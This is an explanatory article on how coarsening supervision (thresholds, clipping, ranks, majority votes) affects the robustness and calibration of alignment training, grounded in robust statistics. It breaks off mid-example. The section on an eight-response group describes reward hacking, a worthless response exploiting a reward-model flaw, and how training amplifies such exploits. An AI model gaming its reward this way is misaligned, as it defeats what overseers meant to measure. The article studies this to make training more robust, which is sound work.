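# When throwing away information makes alignment training more robust

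## What information does alignment training throw away?

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that can already continue text so that its answers become helpful, truthful and safe. They rely on supervision, which consists of judgements from people or other programs about which answers are good. These judgements often lose detail when they are turned into training data. For example, a strong preference and a slight preference for the same answer can produce identical training examples, and a seven-to-three split among ten people can be reduced to a single label.

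Coarsening means replacing a detailed supervision signal with one that has fewer possible values or a smaller range. Although this discards information, it sometimes improves the trained model because the discarded detail contained much of the error. Whether it helps depends on what kind of error the supervision contains and whether the lost detail was needed for something else, especially for teaching the model how confident to be.

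### How supervision reaches a model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good answers. These answers are labels in the plainest sense, since each is the output the model should produce. Developers then collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Annotators can often also mark how much better it is. A common scale has five steps, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight steps with no tie. Lambert reports that most developers then keep only the direction of the preference, so they coarsen the comparisons once before training on them.

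The comparisons go into a reward model, a language model refitted to output one number for a response. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person prefers response *i* to response *j*:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. A gap of zero between two scores means a 50% preference, a gap of 0.85 means 70%, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Only the gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

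Developers can also do without a reward model. A judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses, and it can work from a list of criteria. In the scheme that Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, used for medical, legal and financial questions, the judge returns $v_j = 1$ or $0$ for each criterion, and a weighted sum turns the verdicts into a reward:

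$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Each verdict is binary, but their weighted sum can take many values, with negative weights penalising faults. For mathematics and code, an answer checker often suffices. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the key or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise, so a near miss gets the same reward as nonsense.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The model writes responses, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters based on each response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than some baseline. The change makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

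*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheap way to find the baseline: group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of *G* responses to the same prompt (64 in that paper), which receive scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the advantage of response *i* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean.

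This formula already discards a lot of information. Subtracting the mean removes how good the group was as a whole, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. With two responses, only the sign of the difference remains, so scores of 3.0 and 3.1 give the same advantages, −1 and +1, as scores of 3 and 300. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a problem this causes for models that recommend items to users, where the reward was the share of responders who had named the item. If one list in a group matched an item that one responder out of 40 had named, and the other lists matched nothing, that list received the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this problem. The paper shows that, with these rewards, the scaling factor for groups of eight stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant.

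When all the responses in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If each response passes independently with probability *p*, the chance of this in a group of *G* responses is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight responses, that is under 1% at *p* = 0.5 but 43% at *p* = 0.9. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight, based on published training records.

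*DeepSeekMath* argued for keeping the detail in a reward model's graded scores. GRPO with these scores beat a method that reinforced every correct answer equally and ignored wrong ones, and the paper attributed the improvement to the grading. But GRPO also made wrong answers less likely, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the grading.

### The coarsening operations

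Binarization compares a score with a threshold $\tau$ and keeps only the outcome:

$$b(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) uses the fact that a whole-number score from 1 to *K* equals the number of yeses to *K* yes-or-no questions: "is it at least 1?", "is it at least 2?" and so on up to *K*. Binarization keeps only one of these answers.

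Majority vote takes several labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for the same item and keeps the most frequent:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \#\{\,j : y_j = c\,\}$$

The size of the majority disappears, so ten votes to none and six to four come out alike.

Clipping replaces every value beyond a limit *c* by the limit, $r \mapsto \min(r, c)$, sometimes with a lower limit as well. Scores below the limit keep all their detail. (GRPO contains another step with the same name, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of a response. It leaves the rewards alone.)

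Replacement by ranks keeps the order and throws away every distance. Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, drop the GRPO formula and set

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

where $\rho_i$ is 1 for the best-scored response and *G* for the worst. Their argument is that a reward model learns from comparisons, so the order of its scores deserves more trust than their size. On a summarization task, training on ranks needed only 100 steps to reach the validation reward that GRPO had at the end of its run, and a separate judge rated the two models about level at those points (a win rate of 0.52). That supports the claim about speed. It says little about flaws in the reward model, since the same reward model supplied both the training signal and the validation score.

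### Eight responses, one of them an exploit

Suppose a model writes eight responses to one prompt and the reward model scores them 2.1, 2.3, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3 and 11.0. The first seven are real attempts at the task. The last is worthless and scores high only because of a flaw in the reward model, perhaps a phrase it greatly overrates. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The table gives each response's advantage under plain GRPO, GRPO with scores clipped at 4, GRPO with scores binarized at 2.8, and the rank formula.

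| Score | Plain GRPO | Clipped at 4 | Threshold at 2.8 | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | −0.59 | −1.28 | −1 | −2.00 |
| 2.3 | −0.51 | −0.94 | −1 | −1.43 |
| 2.4 | −0.48 | −0.77 | −1 | −0.86 |
| 2.6 | −0.41 | −0.43 | −1 | −0.29 |
| 3.0 | −0.26 | +0.26 | +1 | +0.29 |
| 3.1 | −0.23 | +0.43 | +1 | +0.86 |
| 3.3 | −0.15 | +0.77 | +1 | +1.43 |
| 11.0 (exploit) | +2.62 | +1.97 | +1 | +2.00 |

The exploit raises the mean to 3.725, above every honest score, so plain GRPO pushes down all seven honest responses, including the best. It does more lasting damage by inflating the standard deviation, which shrinks the advantage gap between the best and worst honest responses from 2.86, in a group of the seven honest responses alone, to 0.43.

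Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that this pattern is general. As one score becomes more extreme, the differences among the clean responses' advantages shrink towards zero, but its own advantage never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight responses. The exploit at 11.0 is already near that limit, so even a score of a million would barely increase its advantage. They also show that a more robust baseline doesn't solve the problem by itself. Using the median (2.8) instead of the mean makes the advantages of three honest responses positive, but the scale stays inflated, and the best of them gets +0.17 while the exploit gets +2.80. Statistics has a long-established theory of why one extreme value can ruin an average and how discarding data affects this.

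Clipping at 4 lowers the mean to 2.85, which gives the three best honest responses positive advantages. The threshold at 2.8 gives the exploit the same score as those three. Ranks separate the honest responses again but still put the exploit on top.

Clipping, thresholds and ranks can shrink or erase the exploit's undeserved lead, but they can't put the exploit below the honest responses, because they never place a higher-scoring response below a lower-scoring one. Reversing the order requires a new judgement from another source. The position of the threshold also matters. A threshold of 5 would have passed only the exploit, giving it an advantage of +2.65 and every honest response −0.38, which is worse than no coarsening at all.

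### Four sources of bad supervision

The word "robust" means something different for each way in which supervision goes wrong.

Errors are independent when a mistake on one example doesn't help predict mistakes on others. Judges make many such errors. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with eight responses each and had the same judge score every response sixteen times from 1 to 10. They measured consistency with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all sixteen passes rank the responses identically and near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.614, below the 0.9 or so that they had guessed stable training needs. Independent errors cancel when labels are combined. If three judges each err on 20% of items, independently, their majority errs on 10.4%, and adding more judges lowers that rate further. Robustness here means that the combined label approaches the right one as labels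 accumulate, which requires each judge to be right more often than wrong.

A shared error recurs in the same direction across many examples, as when annotators or judges favour long answers. If three judges err on the same 20% of items, their majority vote is wrong on that 20%, and so is the majority vote of a thousand judges who share the error. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a reward model. When a prompt asks for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, Novak Djokovic (men's singles) and Robert Farah (men's doubles) are both correct answers. One widely used reward model scored Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3, below the wrong answer Jack Sock at −18.8. Any threshold strict enough to reject Sock also rejects Farah. At most, coarsening limits how strongly a shared error pushes training, without changing the direction of the push.

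The number of errors a judge makes doesn't show what kind they are. Plesner and colleagues trained models on medical questions with different judges, and measured how closely each judge agreed with stronger reference judges on a scale from 0 to 1. Two judges tied at about 0.76. Training with Gemma 4 26B gave some of the best results in the study, while training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before. They did not look for the cause. A difference in the kind of error would explain it, but other things might too.

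A hostile annotator who wants to plant a behaviour can study the training rule and corrupt whichever examples count most. An average-case guarantee therefore isn't enough, and robustness has to mean a bound that holds whatever the attacker does, so long as they control only a limited share of the supervision. To withstand *q* hostile votes, a two-way majority vote needs at least *q* + 1 honest votes that agree. Thresholds limit the effect of any one corrupted score, but they also let some very small corruptions change the verdict. Moving a score from 2.79 to 2.81 flips the verdict at a threshold of 2.8, though it would have little effect under clipping at 4.

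The last source is the model in training, which can find flaws that nobody planted. A flaw that shows up in one response out of ten thousand is negligible as label noise. But once training samples that response and gives it a large positive advantage, the response becomes more probable and appears more often in later groups, so a rare error becomes common. Viswanathan and colleagues make this point about reward models that score equally good answers differently. A model can learn to exploit those differences, so they don't simply average out as noise. Training is robust against such a search if real quality keeps rising as the measured reward rises. The threshold at 2.8 gives some protection, since the exploit earns no more than a good honest answer and training doesn't favor it. But when a prompt is too hard for any honest attempt to pass, that protection is gone and the exploit gets the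 full +2.65. How these effects balance in practice has to be tested in experiments with rewards of only a few levels.

### Calibration

Resistance to errors isn't the only thing at stake. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies: of the claims it makes with 70% confidence, 70% are true. In symbols, for every stated probability *p*,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

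Suppose seven in ten annotators call a certain kind of request safe. A soft label records that proportion as 0.7, while a hard label names only one class. If the hard labels are chosen by majority vote, every request of that kind is labelled "safe", and a model that fits those labels perfectly will predict the most common answer with certainty, even though annotators were divided. Hard labels can preserve the proportion if each request instead gets the label of one annotator picked at random. About 70% of the labels will then be "safe", and a model trained to predict them can recover the 0.7.

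Reward scores also express confidence, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The exploit scores 7.7 above the best honest response, so the formula predicts that people would prefer it 99.95% of the time. Clipping at 4 cuts the gap to 0.7 and the prediction to 67%, which is less wrong because the exploit is worthless. If the eighth response had been a brilliant answer that nearly everyone preferred, clipping would have made an accurate prediction less accurate, yet the eight scores would be the same in either case.

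## Why can an estimate improve when data are discarded?

Coarsening a set of scores can't add information about the responses they describe. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, makes this exact. Suppose a true value $\theta$ produces data $X$, and some procedure then turns $X$ into a coarser record $T$ without any further access to $\theta$. Then

$$I(\theta; T) \le I(\theta; X)$$

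where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Anyone who has the full data can coarsen it themselves, so the best use of the full data must be at least as good as the best use of the coarse record. Yet clipping the exploit's score at 4 gave the honest responses more sensible advantages than the full scores did.

An estimate can improve when data are discarded because the inequality concerns the best possible use of the data, and real learners fall short of that. A learner interprets data through a model of how errors arise. It never gains by discarding data if that model is correct, but a wrong model can make it misread part of the data, and it may then do better without that part.

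Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, illustrate this with a yes-or-no experiment that amounts to tossing a coin. A statistician starts out giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it has some unknown bias. The coin is in fact fair, but recording errors raise the share of heads to 51%. If the statistician assumes that the records are perfect, Bayes' rule gives the following probability that the coin is fair, after $n$ tosses with a share $\bar{x}$ of heads:

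$$P(\text{fair}) = \frac{1}{1 + 2^n\, B(1 + n\bar{x},\; 1 + n(1-\bar{x}))}$$

Here $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. With 1,000 tosses and 51% heads, the probability is 95%. With 100,000 tosses it is about one in two million, so the extra data make the statistician almost certain of something false.

Miller and Dunson's remedy is to assume only that the true share of heads lies close to the recorded one. To a good approximation, this replaces $n$ in the formula with

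$$\alpha_n = \frac{1}{1/n + 1/\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is 1,250 if the statistician expects recording errors to shift the share by about 0.02. However many tosses there are, the formula now treats them as at most 1,250, and the probability that the coin is fair stays near 96%. The method can still detect a large bias. If 56% of 100,000 tosses come up heads, it puts the probability of a fair coin at about 0.4%.

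This protection leaves some uncertainty however much data arrive, and more than necessary if the records turn out cleaner than expected. Miller and Dunson also say that a statistician who can easily model the recording errors should do that instead. Coarsening is for cases where nobody can write down such a model.

### How much damage can bad data do?

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, collected reports of gross errors, such as misplaced decimal points and copying mistakes, and concluded that 5–10% of values are typically wrong. A spot check of medical data in one clinic found 8–12% wrong values.

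The standard description of such data is Peter Huber's contamination model, which Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, writes as

$$F = (1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H$$

Each observation comes from the clean distribution $F_0$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise from a distribution $H$ that can be anything. If many judges score one response, $F_0$ might be a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centred on the response's true quality, while $H$ might describe scores from judges who misread the question or favour long answers. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, also treats a stronger version, in which an adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it, which is closer to what a hostile annotator could do.

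Statisticians use two measures of how an estimator copes. The influence function measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of contamination at one point $x$:

$$IF(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\Delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}$$

Here $T(F)$ is the estimate that distribution $F$ produces, and $\Delta_x$ is a distribution with all its weight at $x$. For the mean, the influence function is $x - \mu$, where $\mu$ is the true mean, so a point twice as far from $\mu$ shifts the estimate twice as much, without limit. For the median of a standard Gaussian, the influence function is about +1.25 for every point above the centre and −1.25 for every point below, so a score of a million shifts the median no more than a score of 1 does.

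The breakdown point, which concerns large amounts of contamination, is the largest share of the data that an attacker can replace with arbitrary values while the change in the estimate stays bounded. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since one bad value can move it anywhere. The median's is just under one half, which Loh notes is the highest possible for any estimator that changes by c when c is added to every value.

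### Between the mean and the median

The median discards nearly everything about an observation except which side of the estimate it falls on. This is easiest to see by defining the estimate $T$ as the solution of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(x_i - T) = 0$$

With $\psi(t) = t$, the solution is the mean. With $\psi(t) = \mathrm{sign}(t)$, which binarizes each deviation, it is the median. (If the data are labels coded 0 and 1, the median is the majority vote.) Huber's estimator lies between the two and clips each deviation at a limit $k$:

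$$\psi(t) = \min\{k, \max(-k, t)\}$$

A large $k$ gives the mean and a very small one gives the median. A trimmed mean instead removes a fixed share of the observations at each end and averages the rest.

Hampel compared these estimators on data from ten patients who took two sleeping drugs. The difference in extra sleep between the drugs was 0.8 to 2.4 hours for eight patients, and zero and 4.6 hours for the other two. The table gives the estimates for these data and for the same data with 4.6 mistyped as 46. Its last two columns give general properties of each estimator. For clean Gaussian data, efficiency is the share of the observations that the mean would need to be as precise as the estimator.

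| Estimate | As recorded | With 46 for 4.6 | Efficiency on clean data | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 5.72 | 100% | 0 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.40 | about 95% | 10% |
| Huber's, *k* = 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.38 | about 95% | 50% |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 64% | 50% |

(For Huber's estimator, $k$ is in units of a robust estimate of the standard deviation. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved the 50% figure for clipped estimators of this kind.)

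The typing error more than triples the mean but does not change the other three estimates. Discarding data helps even without the error. The 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 0.70 to 2.46. The interval for a 20% trimmed mean, which drops four of the ten patients, runs from 0.87 to 1.79 and is about half as wide.

Coarsening the data by taking the median instead of the mean loses precision when the data are clean. For Gaussian data with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the mean is $\sigma^2/n$ and that of the median approaches $\frac{\pi}{2}\sigma^2/n$ as $n$ grows. The ratio of the mean's variance to the median's is $2/\pi$, or about 64%, so the median of 1,000 clean scores is about as precise as the mean of 637.

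That price buys a firm bound. The worst that contamination can do to the median is to put all its weight on one side. The median then shifts to the point $b$ where $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b) = \frac{1}{2}$, with $\Phi(b)$ the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below $b$. Solving for the shift gives

$$b = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

At 10% contamination, this is 0.14 standard deviations. The same 10% would move the mean by one standard deviation if the bad values were ten standard deviations away, and by a hundred if they were a thousand away.

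Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends partly on how much data there is. If 1% of scores sit five standard deviations above the true value, the mean shifts by 0.05 standard deviations and the median by 0.013. With few scores, random scatter matters more than either shift, and the mean has the smaller average squared error. Scatter shrinks as scores accumulate but the shifts don't, so the median has the smaller error beyond about 150 scores. Kamath gives a bound on the median's error of order $1/\sqrt{n} + \varepsilon$, in which only the first term falls with more data.

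*John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics* (Huber, 2002) credits Tukey's 1960 paper on contaminated distributions with showing that deviations too slight to notice could badly damage standard methods, and that this was a problem of large samples. In Tukey's example, a small share of the data comes from a Gaussian with the same centre as the rest but three times the standard deviation. When that share is 10%, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70%, and it is no more precise than the median. A lightly trimmed mean, which discards 6% of the data at each end, keeps its efficiency above about 95% for any share from 0 to 10%.

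The standard deviation is even more fragile. On clean data it is more efficient than the mean absolute deviation, another measure of spread, which has an efficiency of only 88%. According to Hampel, 0.18% contamination is enough to reverse that ranking. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is why a single exploit could shrink the differences between seven honest responses.

### Why clipping can be the right answer

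Among estimators of the form above, Huber's has the smallest worst-case variance when the contamination is symmetric and the analyst knows its share and the scale of the clean data. The share determines where to clip:

$$\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} = 2\Phi(k) - 1 + \frac{2\varphi(k)}{k}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density. For 1% contamination, the best limit is 1.95 standard deviations from the estimate, and for 10% it is 1.14. The more bad data there are, the more coarsening pays.

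Huber's derivation also explains why clipping can improve an estimate even though it discards information. The hardest distribution to estimate under the contamination model looks Gaussian in the middle but has exponential tails, which make large deviations far more common than a Gaussian would. Huber's clipped estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for that distribution, meaning it chooses the estimate that makes the observed data as probable as possible. A learner that had all the data and assumed these heavier tails would therefore clip too. Clipping corrects for a mistake in the Gaussian model, which treats a score five standard deviations out as strong evidence when it is much more likely to be an error.

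A high breakdown point isn't the only thing to look for. Huber (who helped to develop the idea) calls uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50% just as foolish as uncritical use of a method with one below 5%. There is also a third measure, local-shift sensitivity, which is the steepest slope of the influence function:

$$\lambda^* = \sup_{x \ne y} \frac{|IF(y) - IF(x)|}{|y - x|}$$

Local-shift sensitivity is 1 for the mean, about 1.15 for Huber's estimator with $k = 1.5$ on Gaussian data, and infinite for the median, whose influence function jumps at the centre. Thresholds have the same weakness, as in the earlier example where a change from 2.79 to 2.81 reversed a verdict. Clipping limits the effect of large errors while only slightly increasing the effect of small ones.

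These guarantees hold for estimating a fixed quantity from data that don't depend on the estimator. In reinforcement learning, training on clipped rewards keeps changing the model's responses, so the guarantees don't apply directly.

### What a threshold costs

The median uses only whether each value is above or below its own estimate, so its threshold is always in the right place. A developer who turns scores into pass or fail has to choose the threshold before knowing the value being estimated, and we can calculate how much a bad choice worsens the estimate.

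The calculation uses Fisher information, $I$, which measures how precisely one observation can determine a parameter. With $n$ observations, the lowest achievable variance is roughly $1/(nI)$. Let a score be $X = \theta + \text{noise}$, where $\theta$ is the true quality and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The full score then has a Fisher information of 1.

Now keep only whether $X$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and write $c = \tau - \theta$ for the distance from the true quality to the threshold. The probability of a pass is $p = 1 - \Phi(c)$. If $\theta$ rises slightly, $p$ rises at the rate $\varphi(c)$. For a yes-or-no outcome, Fisher information is the square of this rate divided by the variance of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, which gives

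$$I(c) = \frac{\varphi(c)^2}{\Phi(c)\,[1-\Phi(c)]}$$

| Distance from true quality to threshold | Information kept | Pass-or-fail results worth 100 full scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 157 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44% | 228 |
| 2 standard deviations | 13% | 763 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5% | about 6,900 |

A pass mark at the centre loses as much information as the median does. With a pass mark two standard deviations away, reaching the same precision takes nearly five times as many pass-or-fail results, because almost 98% of them come out the same. A pass mark far above or far below a model's current ability has this problem.

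*Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (Oda, 2026), a paper on the statistics of particle-scattering experiments, represents each step of recording and reducing data as a transformation that can only preserve or reduce Fisher information. The information lost equals the variation that the coarser record can no longer resolve. In the Gaussian case, a threshold replaces every score on one side with that side's average, and the loss is the variance of the scores around those averages.

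By the same reasoning, three levels keep 81% of the information, four keep 88% and eight keep 97% if the cuts between them are in the best positions. So a scale with a handful of well-placed levels loses little information about the quality of a response, provided that the noise is Gaussian and the levels cover the range where the scores fall.

Moving the threshold is another solution. In *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, Kipnis and Duchi (2019) studied how accurately a mean can be estimated from one bit per observation. If each threshold can depend on earlier bits, the best achievable efficiency is that of the median, which is 64% for Gaussian data. In large samples, it is enough to adjust the threshold once, using some of the bits to make a rough estimate and placing the threshold there for the rest. If each bit depends only on its own observation, no scheme reaches that efficiency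 for every possible true mean.

How much information a threshold keeps also depends on what the learner is estimating. A threshold at the true quality keeps 64% of the information about quality but none about the spread of the scores, because half of them pass whether the spread is large or small. The pass rate depends only on $(\theta - \tau)/\sigma$. For example, 69% of scores pass if the quality is half a point above the threshold and the noise is one point, or if the quality is a full point above and the noise is two. More results at that threshold cannot distinguish the two cases, though results at a second threshold could. Thresholding can therefore remove information the learner needs if it must report how certain it is about a score, and not just whether the response is good.

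### Errors that coarsening can't remove

A bound on the size of an error does not determine its direction. Suppose response A is truly better than response B by 0.10 standard deviations, but a tenth of the judges give B a very high score because it is long. B's median rises by 0.14 standard deviations, which puts B ahead. The median limits the error, since the mean might have put B much further ahead, but a model that learns only which response won would learn the wrong preference in either case.

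A cleverer estimator couldn't guarantee a smaller shift, because contamination can make two different centres produce the same distribution of scores. For example, the clean scores could follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred at either −0.14 or +0.14. A ninth of the area under each curve lies outside the other. If a tenth of all scores are contamination, the clean scores make up nine-tenths, and a ninth of that is one-tenth. In either case, there is exactly enough contamination to fill the region where the other curve is higher, which makes the two overall distributions identical.

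Any estimator must give the same answer in both worlds, so in one of them it is off by at least 0.14. The median's largest possible shift is also 0.14, so no estimator has a better worst case. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) proves more generally that a share $\varepsilon$ of contamination can hide the difference between any two distributions within $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of each other in total variation distance, the measure behind the "ninth" above. More data of the same kind can't separate the two worlds. That requires outside evidence, such as answers whose quality is already known.

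When each observation consists of many numbers, simple coarsening can do much worse than this limit. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) shows that the unavoidable error stays of order $\varepsilon$ in any number of dimensions $d$, while taking the median of each coordinate can produce an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. If judges score responses on 100 independent criteria, the same corrupt tenth of the judges can shift every median by 0.14 standard deviations, which puts the combined estimate 1.4 standard deviations from the truth.

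Better methods use more of the detail in the data. Kamath describes algorithms from 2016 that measure how the coordinates vary together. A small share of bad points can't move the mean far without also increasing the variance in some direction, so unusually high variance is a sign of contamination. Medians taken one coordinate at a time ignore that evidence. Here, discarding less makes the estimate more robust, although the computation is harder.

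Extreme values can also be genuine. In Hampel's example of income, a few very large values belong to the population and have a real effect on its average, so an analyst who wants that average can't treat them as mistakes. Similarly, if an answer seriously harms one user in twenty and doesn't affect the others, the median and the 10% trimmed mean of the harm are both zero, because both estimators discard the cases that matter most.

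## Should several annotators' labels be merged into one?

Developers who pay five people to label the same example often train only on the majority label. The effect on the rule the model learns depends on how well the model's assumptions match the way people label. The guarantees for the median aren't enough to determine whether majority voting is wise, because they are about estimating one fixed quantity, and a model has to learn a rule that covers many examples.

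Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse this choice mathematically. They consider $n$ examples, each described by a list of numbers $x$, and $m$ annotators who independently answer yes ($y = +1$) or no ($y = -1$) with probability

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-y\langle \theta^*, x\rangle}}$$

Here $\langle \theta^*, x\rangle$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, with weights $\theta^*$. Annotators are more likely to answer yes when the sum is positive, and they agree more the further it is from zero. The direction of the vector $\theta^*$ determines which answer is more likely for each example, and its length determines how confident the predictions are. Doubling every weight doesn't change which answer is more likely, but it raises a confidence of 70% to 84%.

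Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Cheng and colleagues compare fitting it to all $nm$ labels with fitting it to the $n$ majority votes.

### What the majority vote costs

Suppose first that the formula above is correct and the features follow a Gaussian distribution. Both methods then find the right direction as the number of examples grows, but their estimates scatter around it by different amounts. For large $m$,

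$$\text{variance with all labels} \approx \frac{c_1}{nm}, \qquad \text{variance with majority votes} \approx \frac{c_2}{n\sqrt{m}}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on $n$ or $m$. Quadrupling the number of annotators cuts the variance to a quarter if the model learns from every label, but only to a half if it learns from majority votes.

The loss comes from examples on which annotators mostly agree. The table shows how much of the Fisher information about the weighted sum remains when 25 labels are merged into one majority vote.

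| Chance that one annotator says yes | Chance that the majority says yes | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 85% | 45% |
| 70% | 98% | 12% |
| 90% | almost 100% | under 0.001% |

When annotators are evenly split, taking the majority vote loses about as much information as thresholding a set of scores at its centre. When the true rate of yes labels is 90%, the majority will almost certainly say yes, but it would at 80% too, so the vote gives almost no information about the rate. Only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the examples are close enough to an even split for the majority vote to be informative, which accounts for the lost factor of $\sqrt{m}$.

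How much majority voting loses therefore depends on how hard the task is. If most examples are close calls, it is nearly as efficient as using every label. If almost none are, adding annotators can make the majority-vote estimate worse, because the votes become so consistent that some set of weights classifies nearly every training example correctly. Logistic regression can then keep increasing the weights without converging.

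Majority voting also changes what the model's confidence refers to. If each of five annotators says yes with probability 0.7, the majority says yes with probability

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

A model that fits the majority labels perfectly will assign 84% confidence to yes, although only 70% of annotators say yes. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the fitted weights point in the right direction but are too long by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of annotators. For Gaussian features, their equations give $0.91\sqrt{m}$ when $m$ is large. With 25 annotators, the weights are about 4.5 times too long, and an example that splits annotators 60 to 40 gets a confidence of 86%.

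A developer who knows that five people voted independently can convert the 84% back into 70%. Without knowing this, the developer can't make the correction, because a single annotator who says yes 84% of the time would produce the same labels. Cheng and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. Even when the developer knows $m$ and the formula, the length of the weights becomes harder to estimate from majority votes as $m$ grows.

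### When the assumed noise is wrong

Real annotators may not follow the logistic formula. Their agreement might level off at 90% however clear the case is, because people sometimes misread the question. For a model that assumes the wrong curve, Cheng and colleagues show that the variance of the direction learned from all labels has the form

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(A + \frac{B}{m}\right)$$

where $A$ measures the mismatch between the assumed curve and the real one. Extra annotators shrink only the second term. The majority-vote estimate keeps its $1/\sqrt{m}$ improvement, so with enough annotators it becomes the better of the two.

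If there were enough annotators, their labels would reveal the exact rate of yes answers for each example. A model whose curve has the wrong shape still couldn't match all those rates, so its fit would depend on which examples were in the sample, and adding annotators wouldn't remove that variation. The majority vote depends only on whether the rate is above or below 50%, which the model can get right even with the wrong curve.

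Merging labels by majority vote requires annotators who are more likely to be right than wrong on every example. Where they aren't, voting makes errors more likely. If five annotators each independently have a 60% chance of error on some kind of question, their majority is wrong 68% of the time.

Developers can also learn the curve from the data. Cheng and colleagues first make a rough estimate of the direction, then use the labels to estimate how agreement varies along it, and then refit the model to every label. If the estimated curve converges to the real one, the variance again falls as $1/m$.

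In the experiments, keeping all the labels worked better than majority voting. Cheng and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which contains small photographs in ten classes with about 50 labels per image, and turned it into ten yes-or-no tasks such as "cat or not". On the full set the two methods hardly differed, because annotators were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. They then kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed, described each by 40 features from a pretrained image network, and varied the number of annotators from 1 to 45. Both methods classified better with more annotators, but majority voting improved less. Majority voting also produced miscalibrated models in all the experiments on real data, including those on BlueBirds, a set of bird photographs. Here the penalty for assuming the wrong curve was evidently too small to outweigh the information lost by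 merging labels.

In a further experiment on CIFAR-10 images with simulated annotators, methods that estimate each annotator's reliability before combining the labels had lower error than a plain majority vote. Training on the soft labels these methods produce reduced the error further.

*To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) reached a compatible conclusion from a different model, in which annotators mislabel each class at a fixed rate. It favours separate labels when error rates are high or annotators are few. With three annotators, a majority vote cuts an error rate of 20% to about 10%, but a rate of 40% only to 35%, which is a small improvement for discarding two of the three labels. The paper's theorems compare upper bounds on the error, though, so they don't establish which method does better on a particular dataset.

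### When raw labels teach the wrong answer

The assumption about Gaussian features hides a worse problem. Suppose the right answer to every question is yes, and the questions fall into three equally large groups, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Annotators say yes 99% of the time in group 0 and 55% of the time in the other two. A logistic regression sees only the group number, and it has to fit the log-odds of yes with a straight line. A flat line above zero would classify everything correctly, but training finds these probabilities instead:

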